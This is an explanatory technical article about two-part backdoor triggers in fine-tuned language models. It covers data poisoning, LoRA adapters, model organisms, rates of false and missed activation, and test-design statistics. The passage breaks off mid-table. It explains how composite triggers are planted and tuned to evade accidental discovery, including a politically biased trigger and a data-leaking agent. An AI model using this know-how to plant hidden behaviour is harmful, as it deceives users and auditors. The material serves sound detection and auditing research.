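# Two-part triggers in fine-tuned language models: why they misfire and how their reliability is measured and improved

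## What a two-part trigger is and what it should do

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. On all other inputs, the model should act as if it had no backdoor. The trigger may be as simple as an odd phrase at the start of a question. A two-part trigger consists of two separate conditions, and the behaviour should appear only when both hold. In practice, models trained with two-part triggers often follow a looser rule than their makers intended.

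### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training. The developer collects example prompts, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes the result by subtracting any matrix of weights in the original model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model, which gives exactly the change that fine-tuning made to that matrix.

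A developer who wants a model to do something "only when both conditions hold" never writes that rule down in this process. They can supply only examples that fit the rule, and the same examples usually fit several other rules too.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power and storage, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. As Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, explain, LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and adds a small correction beside it:

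$$y = W_0 h + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, U D h$$

The vector $h$ is the layer's input, $y$ is its output, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The matrix $D$ reduces $h$ to $r$ numbers, and $U$ expands them back to full width. (Most papers call these matrices A and B.) Training changes only $D$ and $U$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, $D$ and $U$ together hold about 131,000, which is less than one per cent as many.

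The collected corrections form an adapter, a small file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the base model. Public repositories such as Hugging Face host thousands of adapters, and anyone who downloads one also gets whatever behaviour its maker trained into it.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual method is data poisoning. Someone mixes into the training set some examples that contain the trigger and show the target behaviour, meaning the output that the trigger should bring about. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write the resulting training set as

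$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}$$

and training then proceeds in the ordinary way on the whole mixture. The clean examples keep the model useful, while the poisoned ones tie the trigger to the target behaviour. Few may be enough: Wen and colleagues installed a reliable backdoor with as few as 90. Researchers often state the dose as a poisoning ratio, the number of fully triggered training examples as a share of the original training set.

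In a mild example from Khilar, a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities, and to give the right capital even when the user suggests a wrong one. Khilar then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user's suggestion. The trained model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". One measure of how well this works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of fully triggered test prompts that produce the target behaviour, which is close to 100 per cent in a working backdoor of this kind. The other is accuracy on untriggered questions, which should stay where it was, at about 88 per cent for Khilar's models.

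The idea of a trigger was applied to image classifiers before chatbots. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2019 on a street-sign classifier that could mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the language-model version as a conditional instruction that the model has in effect learned, to do a particular thing if a particular phrase appears. A two-part trigger has two conditions, and both must be met.

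### Who builds backdoored models

Security researchers build two-part triggers to find out what an adversary could do, including how much data an attack takes and which kinds of condition a model can learn. Their scenarios differ in how much the adversary controls. Wen and colleagues assume an outsider who contributes a little of an unsuspecting developer's training data. Obidov and colleagues assume someone who publishes a poisoned adapter for a trustworthy base model. In other work, the adversary supplies the whole model.

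Safety researchers want tools that can find hidden behaviour in a model, but they can only tell whether a tool works by testing it on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call fine-tuning on a narrow domain an essential tool for making research models with known unusual properties.

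In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to make 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They gave an automated investigator various tools and counted how often it named the right behaviour. Some of these models have no trigger; for example, some flatter the user in many of their answers. For *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), researchers trained 12 backdoored copies of one small model, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, to test a scanner that recovers trigger phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from a known hidden behaviour and tried to work out which circumstances set it off.

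The two groups overlap. Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) designed an attack in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* and also released 840 clean and backdoored models so that others could develop defences.

The target behaviour can be harmless in much of this research. Gaperon, a suite of English-French language models, contains triggers that make an English text continue in another language, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports an attack success rate of up to 99 per cent for them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies one Gaperon model with a nine-token Latin trigger. It favours a language switch because nobody has to plant toxic text or unsafe code in a model, and because a program can measure a change from English to French far more precisely than it can measure harm.

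The same study argues that harmless backdoors can teach us about harmful ones because both pose the same computational problem. In either case, the model has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its layers and redirect the output. This seems right for detection, which is what matters for two-part triggers. It is less clear for the output, because a harmful behaviour, unlike a switch into French, may have to compete with the model's safety training.

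### The whale-fact model

Suppose a researcher wants a model that ends its answer with a fact about whales only when two conditions hold:

- **A:** the system message names Marlow, a fictional company. (The system message is the block of instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation.)
- **B:** the user asks about gardening.

If a user asks a Marlow assistant when to prune roses, it should give ordinary pruning advice and then add a sentence about whales, such as the length of a blue whale. The trigger has two conditions, whether the assistant is Marlow and what the question is about, so there are four possible cases. In the three cases where the conditions aren't both met, the assistant should answer normally without the added sentence.

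| Case | System message | User's question | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Does not mention Marlow | How long should I boil rice? | Ordinary answer |
| A only | Names Marlow | How long should I boil rice? | Ordinary answer |
| B only | Does not mention Marlow | When should I prune roses? | Ordinary answer |
| Both | Names Marlow | When should I prune roses? | Ordinary answer, then a whale fact |

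A partial trigger is a prompt in which exactly one of the two conditions holds. Partial triggers distinguish this problem from the simpler one of a single-condition trigger. Wen and colleagues' general definition of a backdoor requires normal behaviour on clean inputs and the target behaviour on triggered ones, but it does not specifically address inputs that contain half of a trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the requirement that the behaviour appear only when every part of the trigger is present.

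The model can break the rule in two ways. In a false activation, the target behaviour appears although the full trigger is absent, as when a Marlow customer asks about rice and gets a fact about whales. In a missed activation, both conditions hold but the behaviour does not appear. A model can make both kinds of error. For example, if it adds its whale fact to half of all gardening answers, whoever the operator is, it misses half of the cases where both conditions hold and falsely activates on half of the gardening questions from other operators' customers.

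*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports results for an ordinary phrase trigger, "tell me seriously", inserted into 5 per cent of the training data. On SST2, which contains short film-review excerpts, the full phrase produced the target output 99.23 per cent of the time and the single word "seriously" 20.94 per cent. On IMDB, which contains longer film reviews, the figures were 72.94 and 15.93 per cent, so the full phrase failed on more than a quarter of the inputs. The figures for "seriously" alone probably overstate false activation somewhat, because a classifier sometimes picks the target label through ordinary error.

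The behaviour can also depend on a feature that nobody intended, and this error is harder to spot. Suppose the researcher wrote all the Marlow gardening examples in one sitting, and every question happens to begin with "Hi there". The model may then learn to give whale facts in response to the greeting. Sometimes this will look like false activation (a question about tax returns that begins with "Hi there" gets a whale fact) and sometimes like missed activation (a question about compost without the greeting gets none). If the researcher takes the test prompts from the same batch as the training prompts, the error may not show up at all, because the greeting and the trigger always appear together and all four cases come out right.

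Wen and colleagues guarded against this risk when they needed poisoned inputs of a certain length. They avoided repetitive filler and abrupt cuts because the model might have learned to respond to the clumsy wording instead of the length.

### Forms of two-part trigger

Researchers have built two-part triggers out of quite different materials.

- **Two words in different parts of a prompt:** Huang and colleagues put one ordinary word in the instruction and another in the text to which the instruction applies.
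- **A word plus an input length:** Wen and colleagues required that the input start with "cf" and also reach a minimum length.
- **A word plus an image:** Walmer and colleagues trained models that answer questions about pictures to reply "wallet" when the question began with "consider" and a small patterned patch sat in the middle of the picture.
- **A speaker's identity plus a request:** Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, made a model whose answers lean politically only when the user claims an official federal position and also asks for a view on policy.

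Krčo and colleagues mention a related design from earlier work, which scattered pieces of a trigger over a whole conversation. Their own speech models respond to a single condition, the sound of one person's voice, but this shows that a speaker's identity can act as a trigger without anyone stating it in words.

Some of these conditions are easier for a program to check than others. A program can easily search for the string "cf" or count the input's length. Whether the user has asked for a view on policy is a semantic condition, which depends on what the prompt means and has no fixed wording. The whale-fact model has one condition of each kind. Condition A is close to a string match on "Marlow". Condition B has to cover roses, compost, slugs and unripe balcony tomatoes, in whatever words the user chooses.

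### Why use two conditions

A trigger has two parts mainly so that ordinary users don't set the behaviour off by accident. Accidents are a problem for attackers because they reveal that the backdoor exists, and for researchers because they blur the difference between triggered and normal behaviour.

The obvious precaution with a single trigger is to choose something rare. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compared how often candidate words occur in three large collections of conversations before settling on "dormant". But a designer who wants the trigger to be a topic, such as gardening, or a kind of user can't make it rare. Adding a second condition gets around this, since two fairly common things may seldom occur together. Huang and colleagues make this argument for words in a prompt. Walmer and colleagues go further, claiming that spreading triggers over several kinds of input makes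 the chance of accidental discovery "exponentially smaller".

How much smaller depends on how the two conditions are related. The probability that both hold is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the probability of B among the cases in which A already holds. Say that one conversation in 100 runs under a Marlow system message, and that one in 50 of those is about gardening. The full trigger then turns up by chance in one conversation in 5,000. Now make Marlow a seller of garden tools, with nine in ten of its customers asking about plants. The figure becomes roughly one in 111, hardly better than condition A alone. Walmer and colleagues' claim is reasonable for an odd patch on a photograph and a particular opening word, which have no reason to occur together. It does not carry over to every pair of conditions.

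The arithmetic also assumes that the model requires both conditions. If it has learned to respond to gardening alone, and one conversation in 50 is about gardening regardless of the operator, the whale facts appear 100 times as often as the intended one in 5,000.

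## Measuring whether both conditions are needed

A test of a two-part trigger has to cover all four cases: both conditions hold, only the first holds, only the second holds, or neither holds. Comparing only prompts that meet both conditions with prompts that meet neither cannot show whether both are needed. The table gives the share of prompts that would produce the target behaviour under four rules a model might have learned.

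| Rule the model has learned | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions required | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A is enough | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B is enough | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Either is enough | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The "neither" and "both" columns are identical in every row, so the shortcut can't distinguish the intended rule from the other three. If the whale-fact model adds a whale fact to every Marlow gardening answer and to none of the rice answers it gives other companies' customers, it may be following any of the four rules, and only testing partial triggers can show which.

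### The rates that researchers report

When Huang and colleagues calculate the ASR, they count every fully triggered test prompt. Their false triggered rate (FTR) uses prompts with an incomplete or misplaced trigger, and it leaves some of them out:

$$\text{FTR} = \frac{\text{remaining prompts whose output matches the target}}{\text{prompts whose correct answer does not already contain the target}}$$

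The exclusion matters when the target can also be a correct answer. In one of their tasks, the model names the emotion in a short message, and the backdoor makes it answer "joy". If the message is joyful, "joy" is correct and the answer is no evidence about the trigger. The FTR excludes such messages, but the ASR includes them. Models with no poisoned training therefore have an ASR of about 16 per cent on this task, while their FTRs lie between 1.5 and 3 per cent. An ASR of 50 per cent would mean that the trigger had changed about 40 per cent of the answers that would otherwise not have been "joy", since (50 − 16) / (100 − 16) is roughly 0.40. An ASR for a classification task is therefore hard to interpret without the unpoisoned model's score.

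A trigger made of two words, one in the instruction and one in the input, can misfire in several ways, and Huang and colleagues report seven separate FTRs for their text tasks. They test each word alone in its proper part of the prompt, each word alone in the other part, both words in the instruction, both in the input, and the two words swapped. Reporting these rates separately is sensible because an average could hide one high rate. If six rates were zero and one was 35 per cent, the average would be only 5 per cent.

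For model organisms, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, define a target-behaviour rate:

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x) \in Y(x)\}\big]$$

To estimate $r$, a researcher runs the model $M$ on prompts $x$ drawn from the triggered prompts $D_{\text{trig}}$, scores each output 1 if it belongs to $Y(x)$, the set of outputs that count as the behaviour for that prompt, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. The counterfactual rate $r_c$ is the same average over prompts that lack the trigger feature. If $r$ and $r_c$ are both high, the model produces the behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues built pairs of test sets from medical exam questions that differed only in whether a feature such as the patient's age appeared, and set a threshold for each rate before accepting a model for study.

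With a two-part trigger, "removing the trigger feature" could mean removing A, removing B or removing both. A researcher who removes both gets the "neither" column of the table above, and a low $r_c$ is then no evidence of how the model responds to partial triggers. The measure works well enough for two-part triggers if the researcher calculates it three times, once for each way of breaking the trigger.

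A third approach uses near misses, which are triggers that look similar to the real one but are distinct from it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. Besides the ASR, they measured clean accuracy (the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English) and near-trigger accuracy (the share of outputs that stay in English when the prompt contains a near miss). The rate of false activation is 100 per cent minus near-trigger accuracy.

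Near-triggers revealed errors that did not appear on clean prompts. One model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for a different target behaviour never misfired on clean prompts but misfired on 7 per cent of near-triggers (a near-trigger accuracy of 93 per cent). In another experiment, the poisoned examples did not change clean accuracy but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, and further training on clean text brought it back almost to 100 per cent. Near-trigger accuracy still can't replace an FTR, because a misspelled trigger phrase tests how exactly the model has learned the spelling. Testing whether the model needs every word requires a phrase with one of its words missing.

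### A worked example with 200 prompts per case

Suppose the researcher writes 200 gardening questions and 200 questions on other subjects, then runs every question twice, once under a Marlow system message and once under another company's. This gives 200 prompts for each of the four cases. Because the same questions appear with and without Marlow, a difference between those cases can't come from the choice of questions. The results below are invented.

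| Case | Answers with a whale fact | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0 to 1.5% |
| A only | 62 of 200 | 31% | 25 to 38% |
| B only | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.8 to 5% |
| Both | 186 of 200 | 93% | 89 to 96% |

The ASR is 93 per cent, so 7 per cent of activations are missed. The FTR is 31 per cent for A alone and 2 per cent for B alone. Pooling the two partial triggers gives an FTR of 16.5 per cent (66 out of 400), which is far from the rate for either one.

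When Marlow is present, a gardening question raises the rate of whale mentions from 31 to 93 per cent, a gain of 62 points. When the question is about gardening, adding Marlow raises the rate from 2 to 93 per cent, a gain of 91 points. The model therefore relies heavily on the company name and less on the topic, and nearly a third of Marlow customers who ask about something else will get an answer that mentions whales.

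The interaction contrast combines all four rates into one number:

$$I = p_{\text{both}} - p_{A} - p_{B} + p_{\text{neither}} = 0.93 - 0.31 - 0.02 + 0 = 0.60$$

The score measures how much the two conditions together affect the behaviour, beyond the effect of each alone. A model that requires both conditions scores 1, a model that responds to one and ignores the other scores 0, and a model that responds to either scores −1. With 200 prompts per case, chance alone can shift the score by about 0.08 in either direction.

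The contrast is useful for ranking models, but it can't replace the four rates. A second model that gives whale facts on 60 per cent of Marlow gardening questions and never anywhere else would also score 0.60. Its only fault would be missed activation, so it would need a different repair from the first model.

The zero in the first row needs some care too. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no whale facts in 200 independent prompts is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

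$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

so a true rate of nearly 1.5 per cent would still produce a clean sheet one time in 20. A handy approximation for this upper bound is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. To show that a rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 prompts without a single activation, and to show that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

### How common each case is in use

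The researcher chose 200 prompts for each case, but real users won't send the four kinds in equal numbers. The share of activations that the designer intended depends on how often each case occurs:

$$\text{intended share} = \frac{f_{\text{both}}\, p_{\text{both}}}{f_{\text{both}}\, p_{\text{both}} + f_A\, p_A + f_B\, p_B + f_{\text{neither}}\, p_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $f$ is the frequency of a case in use, and each $p$ is the rate from the test. If prompts with only A are 100 times as common as full triggers, and we ignore the other two cases for now, the model produces 0.93 intended whale facts and 31 unintended ones for every full trigger. About 3 per cent of the whale facts are then intended (0.93 / 31.93).

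This is a poor result for a model with an ASR of 93 per cent. If a safety researcher collected whale-fact answers from the model's logs to work out the trigger, 97 of every 100 would suggest the wrong rule.

The cases left out can matter just as much. In the earlier Marlow example, one conversation in 100 runs under Marlow's system message and one in 50 is about gardening, regardless of the operator. Out of 5,000 conversations, one therefore contains the full trigger, 49 have only A, 99 have only B and 4,851 have neither. At the measured rates, about 5 per cent of whale facts are intended. But the test showed only that the "neither" rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. If it were actually 1.5 per cent, those 4,851 conversations would add some 72 whale facts, and the intended share would drop to about 1 per cent. The case with the most traffic should therefore get the most test prompts.

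The same arithmetic can set a target before testing begins. If A-only prompts are 100 times as common as full triggers and the designer wants at least half of all activations to be intended, the A-only rate must be below 0.93 per cent. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting that claim would require about 320 A-only prompts, none of which produces a whale fact.

### Why ordinary queries are a weak test

Many researchers check for false activation by running the model on a large set of general questions. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) ran three tool-using models on 5,000 general questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and recorded how often a hidden behaviour appeared. The behaviour was meant to appear only when a request contained every keyword in the trigger, and each trigger had one to five keywords from a particular subject area.

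| Keywords in the trigger | False activations, Qwen-7B | False activations, Mistral-12B | False activations, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Four or five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On Qwen-7B, adding a second keyword cut false activations from about 60 in 5,000 general questions to about 15. This drop does not establish that the model needs both keywords, because general questions seldom contain either. If 15 of the 5,000 questions happened to include the first keyword, a model that ignored the second could produce the same 0.3 per cent. The model might have learned to require both words, or it might have come to rely on one word that is rarer than the single-word trigger.

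Testing requests that contain only some of the keywords would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhang and Pei report no such test. Their other measurement uses 1,000 fully triggered requests per configuration. The clean examples in their training data contain no trigger words, so nothing in training showed the models how to respond to part of a trigger. The paper lists both a single keyword and a pair containing it as triggers, and it is unclear whether one model learned both. If so, that keyword alone was a full trigger, so it cannot serve as a partial trigger when testing the pair.

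The figures do measure how often someone asking general questions would run into the behaviour by accident. They are a poor guide for people who use a model for its special subject, because those people type the keywords often. In the whale-fact model, a test on general questions would consist almost entirely of the "neither" case, so the 31 per cent error on A-only prompts would barely affect the result.

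### Prompts, repeated answers and training runs

An ASR of 93 per cent could describe two different models. In one, every prompt produces a whale fact 93 per cent of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. In the other, 186 of the 200 prompts always produce one and the remaining 14 never do. A test with one answer per prompt cannot distinguish the two.

The difference matters because prompts that never work probably have something in common. They might all be about houseplants, or be so long that the software cuts off the system message before the model reads it. A researcher who sees only the average will attribute the 7 per cent to chance and not look for the pattern.

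Running each prompt several times separates the two models quickly. In the first, the chance that a given prompt fails three times in a row is 0.07³, about 0.0003, so the researcher would expect hardly any such prompts among 200. In the second, there would be 14. Being sure about a particular prompt takes more answers, because even ten failures out of ten are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. Repeats are useful only if the model samples its words at random, as most deployed models do. If the software always takes the most probable next word, the model will normally repeat its first answer.

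Repeated answers do much less for the precision of the average. With $N$ prompts and $m$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{N m}$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from randomness among answers to the same prompt. Raising $m$ shrinks only the second. Suppose a researcher collects ten answers to each of 20 prompts and measures a rate of 93 per cent. Treating the 200 answers as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.8 percentage points. But if each prompt either always works or never works, the test has only 20 independent observations, and the standard error is 5.7 points.

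*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language-model test results, also warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. It credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with quantifying the problem. The library resamples whole groups of related answers when it estimates the uncertainty, so that ten answers to one question stay together. Prompts that share a source need the same care, because 200 rewordings of ten gardening questions are closer to ten independent prompts than to 200.

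Testing a model with more prompts or collecting more answers doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds may produce models that follow different rules. If five runs have an average A-only rate of 31 per cent, all five models may be mediocre, or three may be nearly perfect while two give whale facts to 78 per cent of Marlow customers who ask about something else. The second result would suit a researcher who needs only one good model, but not one who needs a training method that works reliably.

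Published studies differ in how they repeat their experiments. Souly and colleagues trained each of their pretraining setups with three seeds and reported the median of five runs for each setting in their Llama fine-tuning experiments. In one set of GPT-3.5 experiments, they did only one or two runs for most settings and added more at intermediate numbers of poisoned examples, where the results varied more. That seems the right place for extra runs, since chance affects a trigger most when it is half-learned. Zhang and Pei used three seeds and found that the attack success rate varied little, with a standard deviation below 1.2 points in every setting. Huang and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times and averaged the results, which accounts for randomness in the answers but not in the training.

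Three seeds are enough to reveal large differences between runs, but not to establish that a recipe is reliable. By the same reasoning as for the 200 prompts, a recipe that succeeds in three runs out of three could still fail up to 63 per cent of the time. The upper bound falls to 45 per cent with five successes out of five, and to 26 per cent with ten out of ten.

The table turns this arithmetic into reasonable minimum numbers for a model such as the whale-fact one.

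| What varies | How many | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 distinct ones per case | True rate below 1% if there are no activations |
| Answers to the same prompt | 10 for full triggers, 1 elsewhere | Success rate below 26% for a prompt that fails every time |
| Training seeds | 5, or 10 for a claim that the recipe is reliable | Failure rate below 45% or 26% if every run succeeds |

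This comes to 3,900 answers per model and 19,500 over five seeds, which is manageable when the answers are short and a program scores them. Training a model for each seed usually takes more compute than testing it. A researcher who can train only one model can still test it thoroughly, but a single run doesn't support claims about the training recipe.

Comparing two models often takes more prompts than describing one, and *evalci* can calculate how many are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference. With the usual formula for two proportions, detecting a fall in the A-only rate from 31 to 20 per cent takes about 240 prompts per model, and detecting a fall from 31 to 25 per cent takes about 870. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, which would halve the number of misfires in heavy use, takes about 2,300.

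### What counts as activation in free text

Measuring any of these rates requires checking whether the target behaviour appeared. This is harder when the behaviour is a whale fact in ordinary prose, so researchers often choose behaviours that are easy to recognise. Huang and colleagues look for a fixed label or sentence, and Zhang and Pei use a program to read the model's tool calls.

The simplest way to detect activation is to search the output for an exact string, and critics of attack success rate have focused on the failures of this method. For example, a model whose training examples always ended with "A blue whale's heart weighs about 180 kilograms." might, after further training, write "Blue whale hearts weigh around 180 kg" instead. An exact search would record no activation, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. Comparing removal methods by this score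 may therefore favor the one that most changes the wording.

Exact matching is especially risky when only half the trigger is present, because the model may produce a weaker or garbled version of the behaviour, such as a closing remark about sea creatures on a question about rice. A strict search misses these answers, so it can underestimate the FTR while leaving the ASR almost unchanged. Scoring every answer twice, once for the exact behaviour and once for anything recognisably related to it, helps catch them. A large gap between the two scores on A-only prompts means the model is partly responding to A.

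The critics also object that an answer without the target behaviour is not necessarily a normal answer. If a model refuses to answer a gardening question, or repeats the same phrase over and over, it has produced no whale fact, so the result counts as clean. Wang and colleagues describe two models with the same planted habit, each showing it at a rate of 71 per cent. On ordinary chat queries, one responded normally and the other repeated itself. This difference did not affect the target-behaviour rate, but it showed up in a separate test of general conversation. For the whale-fact model, a scorer could sort answers into sound ones without a whale fact, sound ones with a whale fact, and answers that are wrong, broken or refused. The scorer should sort the original model's answers to the same prompts in the same way, because some of those will be wrong too.

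Broad scoring has the opposite problem, because it can count ordinary answers as false activations. If a Marlow customer asks which animal is the largest, any competent model should mention whales. Huang and colleagues' exclusion rule applies here with a small change. Evaluators first run the original model on every test prompt, then remove from the false-activation count any prompt where it mentions whales.

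For free text, the scorer is often another language model. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether answers showed the target behaviour. Such a judge makes mistakes, and these distort the results most when the true rate is low. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary answers as containing a whale fact, it will flag about ten of the 200 "neither" answers even if none contains one, which is more than the four real activations in the "B only" case. A person can fairly quickly check every flagged answer in the three cases where no whale fact should appear, and a random sample of the answers the judge passed as normal.

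## Training examples that leave the rule open

The simplest way to train a two-part trigger is to mix ordinary examples with fully triggered ones. For the whale-fact model, a researcher might collect 1,000 questions about cooking, tax and travel from other companies' customers, each with an ordinary answer. They might then add 100 gardening questions under a Marlow system message, each with an answer that ends in a whale fact. These examples cover the "neither" and "both" cases, but none shows what to do when a Marlow customer asks about rice, or when another company's customer asks about roses.

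A rule based on two yes-or-no conditions, A and B, determines whether the model adds a whale fact in each of four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The ordinary examples, where neither condition holds, eliminate the eight rules that add a fact in that case. The triggered examples, where both hold, eliminate four more that leave it out. The remaining rules are "A", "B", "A or B" and "A and B", which all fit every training example. More examples of the same two kinds would not narrow the choice, because the four rules agree on all of them.

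Training reduces the error on the examples, and here the intended rule and its three rivals all have zero error. The finished model's response to a partial trigger therefore depends on how it learns, including its starting weights, how the algorithm updates them and when training stops.

Real training sets are often a little more informative than this. A large collection of ordinary questions will probably include a few about gardening, and each one counts against "B" and "A or B". But if the researcher wrote the Marlow system message specially for the triggered examples, no ordinary example will contain it, so none will count against "A". The obvious remedy is to deliberately add examples that pair only one part of the trigger with a normal answer.

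### The smallest case

A linear classifier is simple enough to solve by hand. Let $x_1$ be 1 if condition A holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for B. The classifier computes a score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

and treats the input as triggered if the score is positive. It has two training examples, (0,0) labelled normal and (1,1) labelled triggered.

Infinitely many choices of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ separate these two points. A standard way to pick one is to maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In the usual formulation, this means making $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ as small as possible while the normal example scores −1 or lower and the triggered one scores 1 or higher:

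$$b \le -1, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \ge 1$$

Together these require $w_1 + w_2 \ge 2$. Two numbers that add up to 2 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $b = -1$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

The full trigger scores 1, the empty input scores −1, and each partial trigger scores 0. If the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the boundary between the full trigger and the empty input passes through the two partial triggers. A small change to the constant term therefore determines how the classifier treats partial triggers. Changing the constant from −1 to −1.5 makes the classifier require both conditions, and changing it to −0.5 makes it accept either one. Both versions still classify the training examples correctly.

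In practice, developers train by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-f})$, as in logistic regression, we can work out where partial triggers end up. Only the example (1,1) affects $w_1$ or $w_2$, and it changes both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training.

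Now let them start equal, and write $u$ for the score of the full trigger and $v$ for minus the score of the empty input. Late in training, the remaining errors on the two are roughly $e^{-u}$ and $e^{-v}$. With $n_{\text{both}}$ triggered and $n_{\text{neither}}$ ordinary examples, small steps of gradient descent change the two quantities at these rates:

$$\dot{u} = 3\,n_{\text{both}}\,e^{-u} - n_{\text{neither}}\,e^{-v}, \qquad \dot{v} = n_{\text{neither}}\,e^{-v} - n_{\text{both}}\,e^{-u}$$

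The gap $u - v$ settles where the rates are equal. Because the score is linear, the scores of the two partial triggers add up to this gap, and each gets half of it:

$$f(1,0) = f(0,1) \rightarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\,n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{neither}}}$$

With equal numbers of triggered and ordinary examples, a partial trigger gets a score of 0.35, which is a 59 per cent probability of the target behaviour. With one triggered example for every 20 ordinary ones the probability is 24 per cent, and with one for every 100 it is 12 per cent. The full trigger's probability approaches 100 per cent in every case. So the proportions of the mixture alone can tip this classifier from one rule to another, although neither kind of example says anything about partial triggers. (The result agrees with the maximum-margin solution, because the scores of the training examples keep growing and 0.35 becomes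 negligible beside them.)

A neural network can represent "both" more cleanly, with a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

This nonlinear unit outputs 1 when both conditions hold and exactly 0 in the other three cases, so it passes nothing on to later layers until the full trigger is present. A linear classifier with a shifted threshold makes the same decisions, but its score still rises halfway when only one condition holds. However, a unit that outputs $x_1$, or the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, also gives 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). Training examples that cover only those two cases therefore give the network no reason to learn the nonlinear unit rather than one of the others.

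The formula above doesn't predict how a real language model will behave. A language model has to infer A and B from the text instead of receiving them as two numbers, and its internal signal that a question is about gardening may be strong for roses and weak for compost. Fine-tuning also starts from weights that already hold a lot of structure, so one condition often outweighs the other from the start. It usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before training reaches any limit. The count of surviving rules still applies to language models, because it depends only on the examples and not on what learns from them.

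### Fragments of a phrase

Researchers have tested parts of a single phrase more often than two separate conditions. The same problem arises with a phrase, because a model that has only seen the trigger's words together has no examples showing whether all of them are required.

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, discussed earlier, used FLAN-T5-small, which has 80 million weights. The researchers added "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews from SST2, about 2.6 per cent of the training set, and left the labels unchanged. They then counted how often the whole phrase, or "seriously" alone, made the model call a negative review positive. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the whole phrase first, then the figure for "seriously". The phrase had the same position in training and testing, and "fixed" means after the tenth word.

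| Position | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% / 20.9% | 72.9% / 15.9% | 85.0% / 11.7% | 77.5% / 10.3% |
| Start | 93.2% / 23.6% | 67.1% / 12.7% | 59.9% / 8.5% | 83.4% / 7.9% |
| Fixed | 84.9% / 21.1% | 40.6% / 14.4% | 38.4% / 9.2% | 33.6% / 8.2% |
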